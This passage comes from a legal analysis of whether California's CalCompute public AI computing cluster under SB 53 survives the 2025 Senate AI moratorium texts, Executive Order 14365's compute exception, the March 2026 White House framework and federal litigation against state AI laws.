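- NTIA could "deobligate" the grant of a state that was not complying. To obligate money is to commit it legally to a recipient, and to deobligate it is to withdraw the commitment.
- A new subsection (q) would contain the moratorium itself, which would last ten years and cover the same kinds of law as the House version.

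Roll Call's *AI regulation moratorium dropped in Senate budget package* (2025) reported that the committee had replaced the House ban with a condition on the $500 million. But subsection (q) provided that "no eligible entity" could enforce such laws, and the BEAD statute, the U.S. Code's *Grants for broadband deployment*, defines an eligible entity as a state. Read literally, the June 5 text still banned enforcement in every state, including any that refused the money. The arguments about whether the House text covered CalCompute would apply to that text almost unchanged.

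In a revised text on June 25, the committee narrowed the ban and called it a "temporary pause". On June 29, Cruz agreed on a further amendment with Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican who had opposed the moratorium. Their text, the U.S. Senate's *Support for Artificial Intelligence Under the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment Program*, is usually known as the Blackburn amendment.

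| | June 5 text | June 25 text | Blackburn amendment |
|---|---|---|---|
| States that had to stop enforcing AI laws | Every state, on a literal reading | States to which NTIA obligated BEAD money after enactment | States to which NTIA obligated any of the new $500 million |
| Length | 10 years | 10 years | 5 years |
| Money NTIA had to withhold from a state that did not comply | Any BEAD money not yet obligated | The same, and arguably money not yet passed to subgrantees | The new $500 million |
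| Money NTIA could take back | A non-complying state's BEAD grant | A non-complying state's BEAD grant | The BEAD grant of a non-complying state that had accepted new money |

### Whether CalCompute could have qualified

Under the BEAD statute, a subgrantee is an entity that receives grant funds from a state for a permitted use. The University of California would fit that definition. The statute allows for public bodies to take part, and it forbids states to exclude local governments or public utilities from competing for network grants. GovOps would fit less well, because a state agency that ran the cluster itself would both give and receive the grant. The CalCompute section's preference for the university would therefore have helped the project meet the definition.

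California could not have given the money directly to CalCompute, however, because states must award BEAD subgrants competitively. A commercial data center company could have competed too, and might have offered more computing per dollar. The winner would also have had to buy its equipment through purchasing agreements that NTIA negotiated, or show that its own contracts were at least as cost-effective. The June 25 text and the Blackburn amendment set aside $25 million of the $500 million for negotiating those agreements.

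It is less clear whether a university cluster would be infrastructure "for the provision of" AI models. CalCompute would provide processing power, and many users would bring or train their own models. The cluster would qualify easily if it also hosted ready-made models for any campus to use. If it supplied only processing power, California would need to argue that infrastructure counts whenever people use it to make models available.

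The text gives that argument some support. The definition treats AI infrastructure like broadband infrastructure, and a fiber-optic cable helps provide broadband even if one company owns the cable and another sells the service. Supporters also described the money broadly. The Information Technology Industry Council, a trade group, backed it as funding for "AI infrastructure" in a statement that the Senate Commerce Committee reprinted in *Conservatives, Little Tech, and Business Leaders Voice Support*.

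In practice, the answer would have depended on NTIA. Weiner (2025), a former chief counsel of the agency, writes in *Senate May Force States to Choose Between AI Oversight and Universal Broadband* that its decisions about BEAD are particularly hard to challenge in court.

The design study has a weaker claim to the funding. The CalCompute section requires the consortium to produce only a report to the Legislature, and a report does not "construct and deploy" anything. The BEAD statute allows subgrants for "data collection, broadband mapping, and planning", but the neighboring words suggest that this means planning for broadband. The statute also allows any use that the head of NTIA considers necessary to the program's goals. California could have requested the study's costs under that clause, but it would have had no right to them.

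This gap would have cost California little. GovOps estimated that the consortium's work would cost $2.5 million, according to *SB 53* (2025), a bill analysis by California's Assembly Committee on Appropriations. The state could have paid for the study and then sought federal money for the machines. Under the Blackburn amendment, the $500 million would have remained available until September 30, 2030, more than three years after the consortium's report was due.

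### What California would have given up

To receive any of the new money, California would have had to stop enforcing laws that regulate AI. These included two laws then due to take effect in January 2026, one requiring developers to disclose information about their training data and another requiring them to label AI-generated content. *Ranking Member Cantwell Says Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment Does Nothing*, a Senate Commerce Committee release from Senator Cantwell, listed both among the laws the pause would affect.

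The pause would also have applied to later laws. California could still have enacted SB 53, but if it had accepted the money, it could not have enforced the requirements that developers publish safety frameworks and report incidents. The whistleblower rules might have remained enforceable, since they regulate how companies treat employees. The state could have carried out the CalCompute section for the same reasons as under the House text.

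A state that wanted both halves of SB 53 would have had to choose between seeking the new federal money for a public cluster and enforcing safety duties on private developers. A state with no AI laws could have taken the money without giving up anything it was already doing.

If California had taken the money and kept enforcing SB 53, it would probably have risked more than losing the grant. Arnold and Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research organization, expected private lawsuits because the text did not make the loss of funds the only remedy and courts had allowed such suits under a similarly worded federal law on airlines. A frontier developer could therefore have asked a court to block California's Attorney General from enforcing SB 53, even if the Commerce Department did nothing.

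If the Blackburn amendment had become law with the rest of the bill on July 4, 2025, the pause would have ended in early July 2030, nearly three months before the money expired. A state could in theory have kept enforcing its laws for five years and applied at the end, but other states might already have taken all the money.

### A hypothetical California share

The texts did not specify how NTIA should divide the $500 million. The formula in the BEAD statute applies only to the program's original appropriation. It is based mainly on how many homes and businesses lack broadband, which has little to do with a state's need for AI computing. Still, the original shares give a rough idea of how much each state might have received.

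California's original allocation was $1,864,136,508.93, according to NTIA's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces State Allocations for $42.45 Billion High-Speed Internet Grant Program*. The allocations in that announcement add up to about $41.6 billion, so California's share was 4.48 percent. The same share of $500 million would have been $22.4 million. If NTIA had first set aside the $25 million for purchasing agreements, California's share would have been about $21.3 million. These figures are hypothetical, and California might have received more or nothing.

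California's hypothetical share would have covered a little over half of the $40 million that New York's Empire AI consortium paid for Beta, a supercomputer at the University at Buffalo that serves researchers from public and private universities across the state (UBNow, 2026). It would have covered less than half of the $50 million that the University of Utah's AI supercomputer will cost, including its building work, software and operation, according to the Daily Herald's *University of Utah's AI supercomputer set to come online this summer*.

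So the money could have contributed substantially to a first version of CalCompute, but it would not have sustained a large one. New York's Empire AI program alone has about $500 million in funding, as much as the Senate was offering to all the states together. The CalCompute section also requires permanent staff to run the platform and train its users, and a grant to "construct and deploy" infrastructure might not have paid their salaries.

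### The dispute over existing broadband money

California's original allocation of $1.86 billion was about 83 times its hypothetical share of the new money, so the value of the offer depended on whether accepting or refusing it could endanger that allocation.

Cruz maintained that only the new money was at stake. The committee said in its June 25 press release that the pause would apply "if-and only if" a state chose to take part of the $500 million. Broadband Breakfast's *Cruz Revises AI Moratorium, Claims it Doesn't Target BEAD Funding* (2025) reports that Cruz's office also said NTIA had already obligated all the original BEAD funds, so a condition on future obligations could not apply to them.

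Cantwell replied that the text held the entire fund "hostage", and made the argument clause by clause in *Impacts of Section 0012 AI Moratorium Provisions on BEAD Funding*. The June 25 text withheld "amounts made available to carry out this section", and "this section" was the whole BEAD statute. The restriction also covered money for subgrantees' spending. NTIA had obligated the original funds to the states, but the states had not yet obligated them to internet providers, so NTIA could have frozen the money. Every state would have had to certify compliance, even if it wanted none of the new money. NTIA could also have withdrawn a state's original grant and attached the pause when it awarded the money again. Cantwell's example was Utah, which had AI laws and a $317 million allocation.

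Cantwell had the better argument about the June 25 wording. As Weiner observed, if the drafters had meant to restrict only the new funds, they could easily have referred to the subsection that appropriated them. After the Senate's parliamentarian, who advises on the Byrd Rule, told Cruz that the text might need rewriting, the June 27 draft added that reference and fixed nearly all the problems that the Center for American Progress had identified. The Blackburn amendment also tied the pause and the certification duty to the new money by referring to its subsection.

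These changes protected only states that refused the offer. Arnold and Bullock noted that NTIA's power to take money back applied to "grant funds" in general, so a state that accepted any part of the $500 million and then broke the pause, even unintentionally, could also lose its original BEAD grant. Their June 29 analysis found that the Blackburn amendment had not fixed this. Cruz's office did not really dispute it, and said that states could lose existing BEAD funds only if they took the extra money, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Cruz, Cantwell Still at Odds on AI Moratorium and BEAD Funding* (2025). On the figures above, California would have risked about $1.86 billion to gain about $22 million.

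Cantwell also objected that the Commerce Department could refuse to approve a state's broadband plan until the state accepted new money. The amendment did not expressly give the department that power, and Cruz's office rejected the claim. But states needed NTIA's approval before they could spend most of their original grants, and existing law lets NTIA consider whether a plan is "in the public interest". The department could therefore have put some pressure on states through its control over approvals, rather than through the condition itself.

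The final wording may also have left California another way to fund CalCompute. It would have made AI infrastructure a permitted use of all BEAD money, including whatever a state had left after paying for its broadband networks, but the pause applied only to states that took new money. California could therefore have declined its share of the $500 million, kept enforcing its AI laws and asked to spend leftover funds on a cluster. NTIA would have had to agree, and Cantwell's office reported that the agency had just revoked its approvals for uses other than building networks. A motion by Senator Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico would have restricted this use further by requiring states to connect every home, business, library and school before they spent BEAD money on AI, according to Communications Daily's *Senate Democrats Eye BEAD Reconciliation Amendments as Vote-a-Rama Begins* (2025).

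### Changes to the facilitation exception

The June 5 text kept the three conditions of the House exceptions and still required a law to meet all of them. The Blackburn amendment changed the "and" between the first two to "or", so a law could qualify either because its "primary purpose and effect" was to facilitate AI, as in the House text, or because it imposed no special requirements on AI. Either way, it also had to meet the fee condition.

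The CalCompute section would then have qualified because it places no requirement on AI and charges no fee. California would not have needed to argue about research or present effect.

The "or" would also have made it easier to run CalCompute with safety rules. A statute that required users to test their models would have lost the House exception, but with the "or" it could have qualified if its primary purpose and effect was still to facilitate AI. The change would not have helped SB 53's duties on private developers, because their purpose is not to facilitate AI and they impose requirements specifically on AI.

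The looser streamlining wording covered procedures "related to the adoption or deployment" of AI, but the amendment did not add research or development to the facilitation exception. A new test of "undue or disproportionate burden" applied to general laws that affect AI. It would not have mattered to a section that imposes no burden on AI.

The Senate texts also omitted the House exception for criminal penalties, and that omission would have helped CalCompute indirectly. The House exception referred to a "provision" of a law, and that wording was the best textual argument for judging SB 53 as a whole. Without it, a court would have had less reason to refuse to exempt CalCompute because of the safety duties elsewhere in the act.

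### The 99 to 1 vote

The agreement between Cruz and Blackburn lasted about a day. Blackburn backed out and joined Democrats in proposing to remove the AI provision, according to Andrews's *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law moratorium as compromise falls through*. On the morning of July 1, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Cruz voted with the majority, as Communications Daily's *Senate Sends Reconciliation Package Back to House With 800 MHz Pipeline* (2025) reported, and only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted to keep the provision. H.R. 1 became law three days later without the moratorium, the $500 million or the new use for BEAD money.

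At the time, SB 53 had passed the California Senate 37 to 0 and was waiting in the Assembly. The week the moratorium failed, Senator Wiener announced that the bill would expand to cover transparency, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* (2025). By July 8, it required large developers to publish safety protocols and report critical incidents, as the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) shows.

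## The December 2025 executive order's exception for compute and data centers

On December 11, 2025, about ten weeks after Governor Newsom signed SB 53, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which calls for a federal law to override state AI laws. Under the order, the White House's proposal for this law must leave some kinds of state law alone, including laws relating to "AI compute and data center infrastructure".

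CalCompute fits the exception's wording well. But the exception does not protect any state law, because it only instructs two presidential advisers on what to leave out of a proposal. Its history also suggests that the White House had local disputes over data centers in mind rather than public computing clusters, and the proposal it published in March 2026 does not mention compute. Both documents call for overriding state laws that conflict with White House policy or place undue burdens on AI. The CalCompute section probably does neither, which is a better defense than the exception.

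### What section 8(b) governs

An executive order is a president's written instruction to the executive branch, and it cannot displace a state law unless the Constitution or Congress has given the president that power. Most of Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), directs federal officials to take actions such as suing states and placing conditions on grants. Section 8 directs the Special Advisor for AI and Crypto, then David Sacks, and the Assistant to the President for Science and Technology, Michael Kratsios, to prepare a "legislative recommendation" for a federal framework that would preempt state AI laws that conflict with the order's policy.

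Under section 8(b), their recommendation "shall not propose preempting otherwise lawful State AI laws relating to" any of these topics:

- "child safety protections", in paragraph (i)
- "AI compute and data center infrastructure, other than generally applicable permitting reforms", in paragraph (ii)
- "State government procurement and use of AI", in paragraph (iii)
- "other topics as shall be determined", in paragraph (iv)

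A state law has to relate to only one of these topics, so section 8(b) is easier to satisfy than the House moratorium's exceptions, which, read literally, required a law to meet several conditions at once.

The order's exception is also much weaker. If Sacks and Kratsios had proposed preempting every state law on compute, Trump could still have sent the proposal to Congress. California could not have used the order to stop them, because under section 9(c) the order creates no right that anyone can enforce against the United States. Congress can also preempt more or less than the White House recommends.

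The White House soon showed how little 8(b) restrains it. In February 2026 it sent Utah lawmakers a one-line memo opposing HB 286, a Republican legislator's bill that would have imposed transparency and child safety requirements on large AI developers, according to Mintz's *White House AI Policy Update* (2026). The child safety exception did not forbid this because it applies to recommending a federal law, not to lobbying a state legislature. Like SB 53, HB 286 combined a subject on the 8(b) list with one that is not on it, and the White House opposed the whole bill. The compute exception also left the future of data center laws unsettled. A June 2026 Bloomberg Law report, republished by the law firm Bracewell (2026), still treated federal preemption of local data center bans as a possibility.

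Some law firms nevertheless described 8(b) as a general exemption. Hayes, Schenck and colleagues (2025), in *White House Executive Order Creates National AI Policy, Overriding States*, told clients that the order "carves out" state laws on compute and data centers, and that laws on children and on state government use of AI "will not be invalidated". They quoted 8(b) as though it limited the order rather than the recommendation. Manes (2025), in *President Trump Issues Executive Order Curbing "Onerous" State AI Laws*, called the topics "exemptions" and omitted the qualifier about permitting, but did explain that the order does not immediately preempt anything.

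Other summaries were more accurate. Miller Johnson's *New Executive Order Promotes "Minimally Burdensome" Federal Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) and DLA Piper's *New Executive Order aims to preempt state AI regulation* (2025) both tie the exception to the proposed legislation. Arroyo's *Trump Signs Executive Order to Preempt State AI Laws* (2025) does too, though it shortens the exception to "data center infrastructure". Someone who had read only the Hayes summary might conclude that CalCompute already had federal protection.

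### The wording of the compute exception

The exception matters only if the recommendation in Section 8(a) would otherwise cover CalCompute. That section calls for preempting state AI laws that conflict with the order's policy of sustaining American dominance in AI through a "minimally burdensome" national framework. The CalCompute section burdens no company, and a finished cluster would add to the country's computing capacity. To show that the recommendation covers CalCompute, an opponent would have to argue that the policy conflicts with a public competitor to commercial cloud companies, or with the requirement that CalCompute advance "safe, ethical, equitable, and sustainable" AI.

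The exception in 8(b) covers only "otherwise lawful" state laws, meaning those with no other legal defect. It would not cover an unconstitutional state ban on data centers. The CalCompute section has no obvious defect of this kind, since it requires a state agency to write a report for the state's own legislature.

The order does not define "State AI laws," but the term is better read to include laws that promote AI. Section 4 orders an evaluation of "existing State AI laws" and allows officials to use it to identify laws that promote AI innovation as well as onerous ones. An opponent might argue that the CalCompute section is not an AI law because it does not regulate AI. That reading would remove the section from the exception, but also from the preemption proposal in section 8(a), which uses the same term.

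The phrase "AI compute and data center infrastructure" is ambiguous because "infrastructure" may apply to both "AI compute" and "data center" or only to "data center". In ordinary English, a public computing cluster qualifies under either reading.

The phrase "other than generally applicable permitting reforms" is puzzling. Read literally, it takes some state laws out of the exception, so the advisers could propose preempting a state's general reforms to its permit rules. But permitting reforms usually make permits faster or easier to get. The Regulatory Review's *Jockeying for Control of AI Data Centers* (2026) reports that some states now require municipalities to process data center permits more quickly and restrict the grounds for refusing them. The Trump administration also wants faster construction, so it would have little reason to override such laws. It is also odd to call a generally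 applicable permit law an AI law.

The phrase makes more sense if the reforms are federal. On that interpretation, the advisers could not propose preempting state data center laws as such, but they could propose changing the permit rules for construction in general, even if this overrode some state requirements. Congress was considering a bill of roughly this type at the time, the SPEED Act, which would reform environmental permitting generally. The House passed it in December 2025, and *White House AI Framework Proposes Industry-Friendly Legislation* (Kraus, 2026) names it as a bill that the White House might support.

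Neither interpretation threatens the CalCompute section, which does not deal with permits. If California later needed a new building for the cluster, federal permitting reform would be more likely to speed up construction than block it.

### The narrow reading: local control of data centers

On the narrow reading, the exception covers state and local control over where companies build data centers and how they get electricity. The Regulatory Review describes state laws that let commissions decide where large power users may connect to the grid. It also reports that New York Governor Kathy Hochul imposed a moratorium on data center construction and that Maine Governor Janet Mills vetoed a similar one. The CalCompute section does not regulate data centers, so it would fall outside the exception on this reading.

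The drafting history is the best evidence for the narrow reading. The news outlet Transformer published a draft of the order, dated November 19, 2025, that called for a similar legislative recommendation but contained no exceptions. On December 8, Sacks responded on X to critics such as Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, and acknowledged that states would still be able to regulate child safety and local AI infrastructure (MRC Free Speech America, 2025). Three days later, Trump signed an order with exceptions on both subjects. Sacks's post is unusually good evidence of what the White House meant because he was one of the two advisers who had to follow 8(b).

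DLA Piper likewise connected the new wording with local control over data centers, which had drawn attention from both parties. The firm also noted that the November draft had criticized SB 53 and that the signed order did not. The draft objected to SB 53's disclosure and reporting duties, not to CalCompute. None of this suggests that the White House was thinking about public clusters, either to override or to spare them.

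Trump's July 2025 order, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025), used similar language to address the approval and construction of physical facilities. The permitting qualifier in 8(b) also suggests that the drafters had construction in mind. Some early readers of the December order understood the exception that way too. *Trump Signs Executive Order To Combat State AI Regulation* (Hendrix, 2025) quotes it in full but summarizes it as covering "certain laws relating to data centers".

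### The broad reading: any law about compute

On the broad reading, the exception covers any state law whose main subject is AI compute, including a law that provides it. The strongest support for this is the word "compute," which seems redundant on the narrow reading. If the White House had wanted only to leave data center siting to the states, it could have written just "data center infrastructure."

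The July 2025 order also supports the broad reading. According to the White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Accelerates Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025), the order directed the Commerce Department to offer support such as loans, grants and tax incentives to qualifying projects. These could include data centers needing more than 100 megawatts of new power, semiconductor facilities and networking equipment. The administration therefore already associated "data center infrastructure" with equipment as well as buildings, and with public money as well as permits. Under that usage, a state plan to pay for chips in a data center would count as an infrastructure plan.

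Supporters of CalCompute also use "infrastructure" this way. In a press release, the Economic Security Project, an advocacy group, describes CalCompute as a cluster that "provides AI infrastructure for startups, researchers, and entrepreneurs". This shows that the word is a natural description of a public cluster, though it cannot establish what the White House meant.

The broad reading needs a limit. SB 53's safety duties also relate to compute in a sense, because the law identifies frontier developers by how much compute they use in training. If any connection with compute were enough, 8(b) would have stopped the advisers from proposing to preempt the duties that the November draft attacked. The White House can't have intended that. A workable version of the exception would cover only laws whose main subject is compute. The CalCompute section would qualify on its own, but SB 53 as a whole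 would not.

The wording of 8(b) supports the broad reading, and a court interpreting a statute would usually give the wording more weight than the history, which supports the narrow one. But 8(b) was an instruction to Sacks and Kratsios, one of whom had publicly described the exceptions three days earlier, so the White House probably had the narrow reading in mind. Sacks and Kratsios were still free to exempt public computing projects, since 8(b) sets only a minimum for what they had to exempt.

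### How courts have read "relating to"

Congress could copy the compute exception into a statute, which courts would have to interpret. Courts have often read "relating to" broadly in preemption cases. In *Morales v. Trans World Airlines, Inc.* (1992), several states wanted to use their consumer protection laws against deceptive airline fare advertisements. Federal law barred states from enforcing any law "relating to" airlines' rates, routes or services. The Supreme Court held that the states could not proceed, even though their laws applied to businesses generally and did not set fares.

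The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, later explained that *Morales* relied on a dictionary definition under which one thing relates to another if it has some "bearing or concern". The Supreme Court took a similar approach to the federal law on employee benefits in *District of Columbia v. Greater Washington Board of Trade*, also from 1992, describing the words "relate to" as "deliberately expansive".

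The Court has since been more cautious. In a 1995 case about New York's surcharges on hospital bills, *New York State Conference of Blue Cross & Blue Shield Plans v. Travelers Insurance*, it warned that the phrase would have no limit if courts read it as broadly as possible, because everything is related to everything else. It held that the benefits law did not preempt the surcharges.

A broader reading of "relating to" preempted more state law in these cases, but in 8(b) it would preserve more. The Supreme Court's *Montgomery v. Caribe Transport II, LLC* (2026) is a closer comparison because it interprets an exception. Federal law preempts state laws related to trucking companies' prices, routes and services, but states keep authority to regulate safety "with respect to motor vehicles". An injured man sued a freight broker, a company that arranges shipments, for negligently hiring a trucking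 company. The broker argued that its hiring decisions were too far removed from motor vehicles. The Court unanimously disagreed, reading "with respect to" as roughly "concerns".

*Montgomery* would help California if a federal statute used the words of the compute exception. The CalCompute section orders a plan for a cluster, so it involves the machines indirectly, much as hiring a trucking company involves the truck indirectly. According to Steptoe & Johnson's *Is Congress the Next Stop for Freight Brokers*, the Court assumed without deciding that federal law would otherwise preempt the claim. A court could likewise apply the exception to CalCompute without first deciding whether the project regulates AI.

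The whole CalCompute section is about a computing cluster, so it relates to compute even on a strict reading of "relating to." The parties in a lawsuit would probably argue about whether "AI compute and data center infrastructure" includes a cluster that the state itself provides, a question the airline and trucking cases don't resolve. For the order as it stands, those precedents are only a guide to ordinary legal usage, because nobody is likely to sue over the meaning of an instruction to presidential advisers.

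### State procurement and use of AI

If the narrow reading of the compute exception is right, CalCompute might still fit the exception for "State government procurement and use of AI".

Part of the CalCompute section concerns procurement, since it requires a "fully owned and hosted" platform and a description of any contracts the consortium proposes with companies. Officials who wanted to leave a state's AI purchases alone would have little reason to override its purchases of the hardware that AI runs on. An opponent could object that chips and servers are not themselves AI, but that distinction seems too fine for a list of policy topics.

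Whether the word "use" covers CalCompute depends partly on who would use the cluster. University of California researchers who trained or ran models on it would be using AI at a public institution. An opponent could dispute whether the university is part of "State government", because its Board of Regents has considerable independence under the state constitution, but most people would probably accept that it is. If the state rented time on the cluster to a start-up, however, the start-up would be using AI and the state would only be supplying the machines.

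The exception therefore fits a cluster for public universities and agencies fairly well, but one for private companies much less well. SB 53 leaves open which users CalCompute would support. At the design stage, though, a state body is only planning what the state should buy and run, which is close to a core case for this exception.

### The March 2026 recommendation

The order set no deadline for the legislative recommendation. The White House released it on March 20, 2026, as the *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The framework has three pages and a little over 30 bullet points, by Kraus's count. Cooper, Weaver and colleagues (2026), in *Takeaways from the White House's Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, call it "a legislative wish list, not proposed statutory text". Its exact words therefore matter less than those of a bill, but they show how the White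 House had come to understand the exceptions.

The framework asks Congress to preempt state AI laws that impose "undue burdens", while leaving certain areas to the states.

| Subject | What 8(b) told the advisers to spare | What the March framework would spare |
|---|---|---|
| Compute and data centers | Laws relating to "AI compute and data center infrastructure", subject to the permitting qualifier | Zoning laws and state authority "to determine the placement of AI infrastructure" |
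| The state's own AI | Laws relating to "State government procurement and use of AI" | Requirements for "a state's own use of AI", in procurement or in services such as policing and public education |
| Children | Laws relating to "child safety protections" | Generally applicable laws that protect children |

The framework has no general category for compute. Cooper and colleagues read the infrastructure exception as covering siting, and Kraus thinks "determine the placement" refers to a relatively narrow set of land-use restrictions. The White House changed its own phrase about compute and data centers into one about location, which supports the narrow reading of 8(b) but doesn't prove it, because the White House may have decided to protect less than the order required. Kraus suggests that the child safety exception may also have shrunk, from AI laws about children to general laws that happen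 to cover AI.

CalCompute does not fit the zoning exception. The consortium must try to place the cluster within the University of California. This requirement selects a host institution, which in a loose sense determines where AI infrastructure goes, but it does not determine the land on which anyone may build.

The exception for a state's own use of AI is much more promising. It lists public education as an example, which removes most of the doubt about whether a public university counts. As Kraus points out, it also lacks the 2025 moratorium's condition that procurement rules streamline procedures.

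The exception covers "requirements governing" a state's use of AI, a phrase that fits rules better than a construction project. The CalCompute section does contain requirements for a state project, including ownership and staffing, so it could probably qualify. Much of the cluster's work would be research, which an opponent could argue is not a public education service. That argument would be strained, since doctoral students learn by doing research. Private start-ups would be harder to include, as they also are under the order. The California Community Colleges' separate plan to buy chips for AI tutors fits the exception's wording better than CalCompute does.

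CalCompute may not need an exception here either, because a plan for a public cluster seems to impose no burden. The framework also asks Congress to help land-grant institutions provide technical assistance and run demonstration projects in AI. Congress originally supported these universities with grants of federal land, and the University of California is one of them. The request does not protect CalCompute, but it suggests that the White House sees a role for public universities in spreading AI.

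### Whether supplying compute regulates AI development

The framework would also bar states from regulating "AI development", on the grounds that development is inherently interstate and affects foreign policy and national security. CalCompute's purpose under SB 53 is to advance "the development and deployment" of AI, but giving researchers more computing power helps them develop models without regulating how they do it.

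Kraus thinks the bar probably covers laws on how AI models are created. As an example, Kraus cites SB 53's requirement that large developers publish and follow a safety framework, which is a likelier target than the law's incident-reporting requirement. Kraus's examples of laws at risk do not include CalCompute.

Kraus also warns that the White House might describe some data center laws as regulations of AI development. If it did, "development" would include supplying the computing power developers need, and CalCompute would be closer to the forbidden subject. California would still have a good answer, because CalCompute would give developers an additional option they could ignore, rather than limiting what they can do as a ban on data centers would.

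Rules for using the cluster could be more vulnerable, as under the House text. If CalCompute required users to run safety tests while training a model, the state would be setting rules for AI development, although only on its own machines. The exception for a state's own use of AI might cover those rules as requirements for a service the state provides, but the framework is unclear on whether the exception extends to a customer's use of a state service.

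GovOps's proposal for independent safety testing on CalCompute raises the same issue. If the researchers tested models that developers had already released, the state would not be regulating anyone. But a law that compelled developers to submit unreleased models for testing would regulate development, even if the tests ran on a public cluster.

### The AI Action Plan and researchers' access to compute

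The March framework would also prevent states from acting contrary to the "national strategy to achieve global AI dominance". The administration had set out much of that strategy in its July 2025 AI Action Plan, which AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) reproduces. CalCompute shares the plan's goal of ensuring that start-ups and academics have access to large-scale computing power.

The plan's explanation of the problem is close to the case for CalCompute. It says that anyone who wants large-scale compute must often sign a long-term contract with one of the largest cloud companies, which costs far more than most academics and many start-ups can afford. The Economic Security Project makes the related complaint that Amazon, Google and Microsoft dominate the supply.

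The plan recommends a better financial market for compute, where people could buy capacity for immediate or future use, as they can with commodities. It also supports the pilot of the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), a National Science Foundation program that helps researchers get computing power, models and data. The government would work with technology companies to give researchers more access to private resources through the pilot, and would build a "lean and sustainable" organization to run the program. The plan's proposals for access to compute do not include state-owned clusters. But CalCompute would not burden AI or conflict with the national strategy just because a federal official preferred private supply and thought the project a waste of money.

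The plan gives the broad reading of the compute exception only slight support. Manes considered the order's exceptions consistent with the plan's infrastructure initiatives. But the White House places the proposals on access to compute in the plan's innovation pillar, under the heading "Encourage Open-Source and Open-Weight AI". The plan covers data center construction separately, under infrastructure. Officials who wrote "infrastructure" in the December order may therefore have meant construction rather than researchers' access to compute.

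The plan's general policy toward states is more helpful to the CalCompute section. It says the federal government should not interfere with "prudent laws that are not unduly restrictive to innovation", and a law that only requires planning for more computing power does not restrict innovation. But the plan also tells agencies to consider a state's "AI regulatory climate" when they award AI-related funds. An agency could therefore count SB 53's safety duties against California, even if it had no objection to CalCompute.

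## The executive order's lawsuits and funding conditions, which the compute exception does not limit

Sections 3, 4 and 5 of Executive Order 14365 direct federal officials to act against state AI laws without waiting for Congress. Section 3 creates a team of lawyers to sue states, section 4 orders the Commerce Department to identify "onerous" state AI laws, and section 5 uses federal grants to discourage such laws. The compute exception does not apply to any of these sections.

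A lawsuit poses little risk to the CalCompute section, because the section regulates nobody. The greater risk is financial, because if California lost a grant over SB 53's safety duties, it would lose the money for every purpose, possibly including a public cluster. That risk was still mostly hypothetical in early December 2026, because no official list of onerous laws was publicly known and the Commerce Department apparently had not issued the broadband rule that depends on the list.

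### Where the exception stops

In the Federal Register text, the exceptions in section 8(b) limit only the legislative recommendation. Sections 3, 4 and 5 also concern state AI laws but list no exceptions, so it would be hard to argue that those in section 8(b) apply throughout the order. The Justice Department could sue over a state law on data centers without disobeying the order.

The exception might still influence officials informally. The Commerce Department must consult advisers whom the president told to leave laws covered by the exception out of their preemption proposal, so it would find it awkward to call one of those laws onerous.

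The White House separately said it would not target state laws that prevent fraud or protect consumers and children, according to *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News. The story does not mention a similar assurance about compute.

### Suing over a law that regulates no one

The Justice Department set up the AI Litigation Task Force on January 9, 2026, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a free-market legal group. The Task Force's only job is to challenge state AI laws that are inconsistent with the order's policy. That inconsistency helps it choose which laws to challenge, but to win, it must persuade a court that a state law violates the Constitution or conflicts with federal law.

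The order suggests challenging state laws on the grounds that they unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce or that existing federal regulations preempt them. It also allows challenges to any law that is "otherwise unlawful in the Attorney General's judgment". The Institute for Law & AI interprets this as permission for the Justice Department to use any other legal theory it can devise.

The commerce argument would rely on the dormant Commerce Clause, which stops states from discriminating against interstate trade or burdening it too heavily, even if Congress has not passed a law on the subject. The CalCompute section does not restrict trade. For example, it does not change the terms on which a Texas company can sell AI services in California. A finished cluster might take customers from commercial cloud companies, but offering a cheaper service would not regulate those companies.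 The department would have a slightly stronger argument if California closed the cluster to researchers from other states, although courts give states more freedom when they provide a service than when they regulate one.

To argue preemption, the department would need a federal regulation that conflicts with California's plan, and none is apparent. Section 6 of the order directs the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to consider a national reporting and disclosure standard for AI models. Such a standard could conflict with SB 53's transparency reports, but it is very unlikely to conflict with a state agency's report to its own legislature. The FCC has 90 days to begin considering the standard after the Commerce Department publishes its list.

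The department has already used a third argument against Colorado. xAI sued on April 9, 2026 to block SB24-205, the state's law against algorithmic discrimination, and the federal government moved to join the case on April 24. The Justice Department (2026) argues that the law violates the Equal Protection Clause by making companies prevent unintentional disparities between groups defined by characteristics such as race and sex, and by exempting some discrimination meant to increase diversity.

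The nearest thing to this in the CalCompute section is the word "equitable", which describes the kind of AI the project should advance. The word does not sort people into groups or tell a company what its model must do. But the consortium must also recommend how to choose users. If California adopted a recommendation to reserve computing time for applicants of a particular race, it would invite an equal protection claim. A preference for small colleges or rural hospitals would be much safer.

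A lawsuit now would also be premature, because without an appropriation a court would have no consortium to disband and no spending to stop.

It is unclear whether the Colorado case is part of the Task Force's work. The department's announcement does not mention the Task Force, and the department did not immediately answer when a reporter asked about a connection, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). Either way, the case appears to be the federal government's first attempt to invalidate a state AI law since the order, according to Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law* (2026). Cooper, Weaver and colleagues wrote in *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* that it could signal a new effort to preempt state AI laws through litigation.

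News searches found no Justice Department lawsuit over SB 53. If the department did sue, it would probably challenge the duties on frontier developers, and SB 53's severability clause would help the CalCompute section stay in force if the department won.

### Whether one law could be both onerous and good for innovation

Under section 4, the Commerce Department must publish an evaluation that identifies onerous state AI laws. These must include, at a minimum, laws that require AI models to "alter their truthful outputs" and laws that may violate the Constitution by forcing developers or deployers to disclose information. SB 53's safety duties are an obvious candidate for the second group. The evaluation may also identify state laws that "promote AI innovation" consistent with the order's policy.

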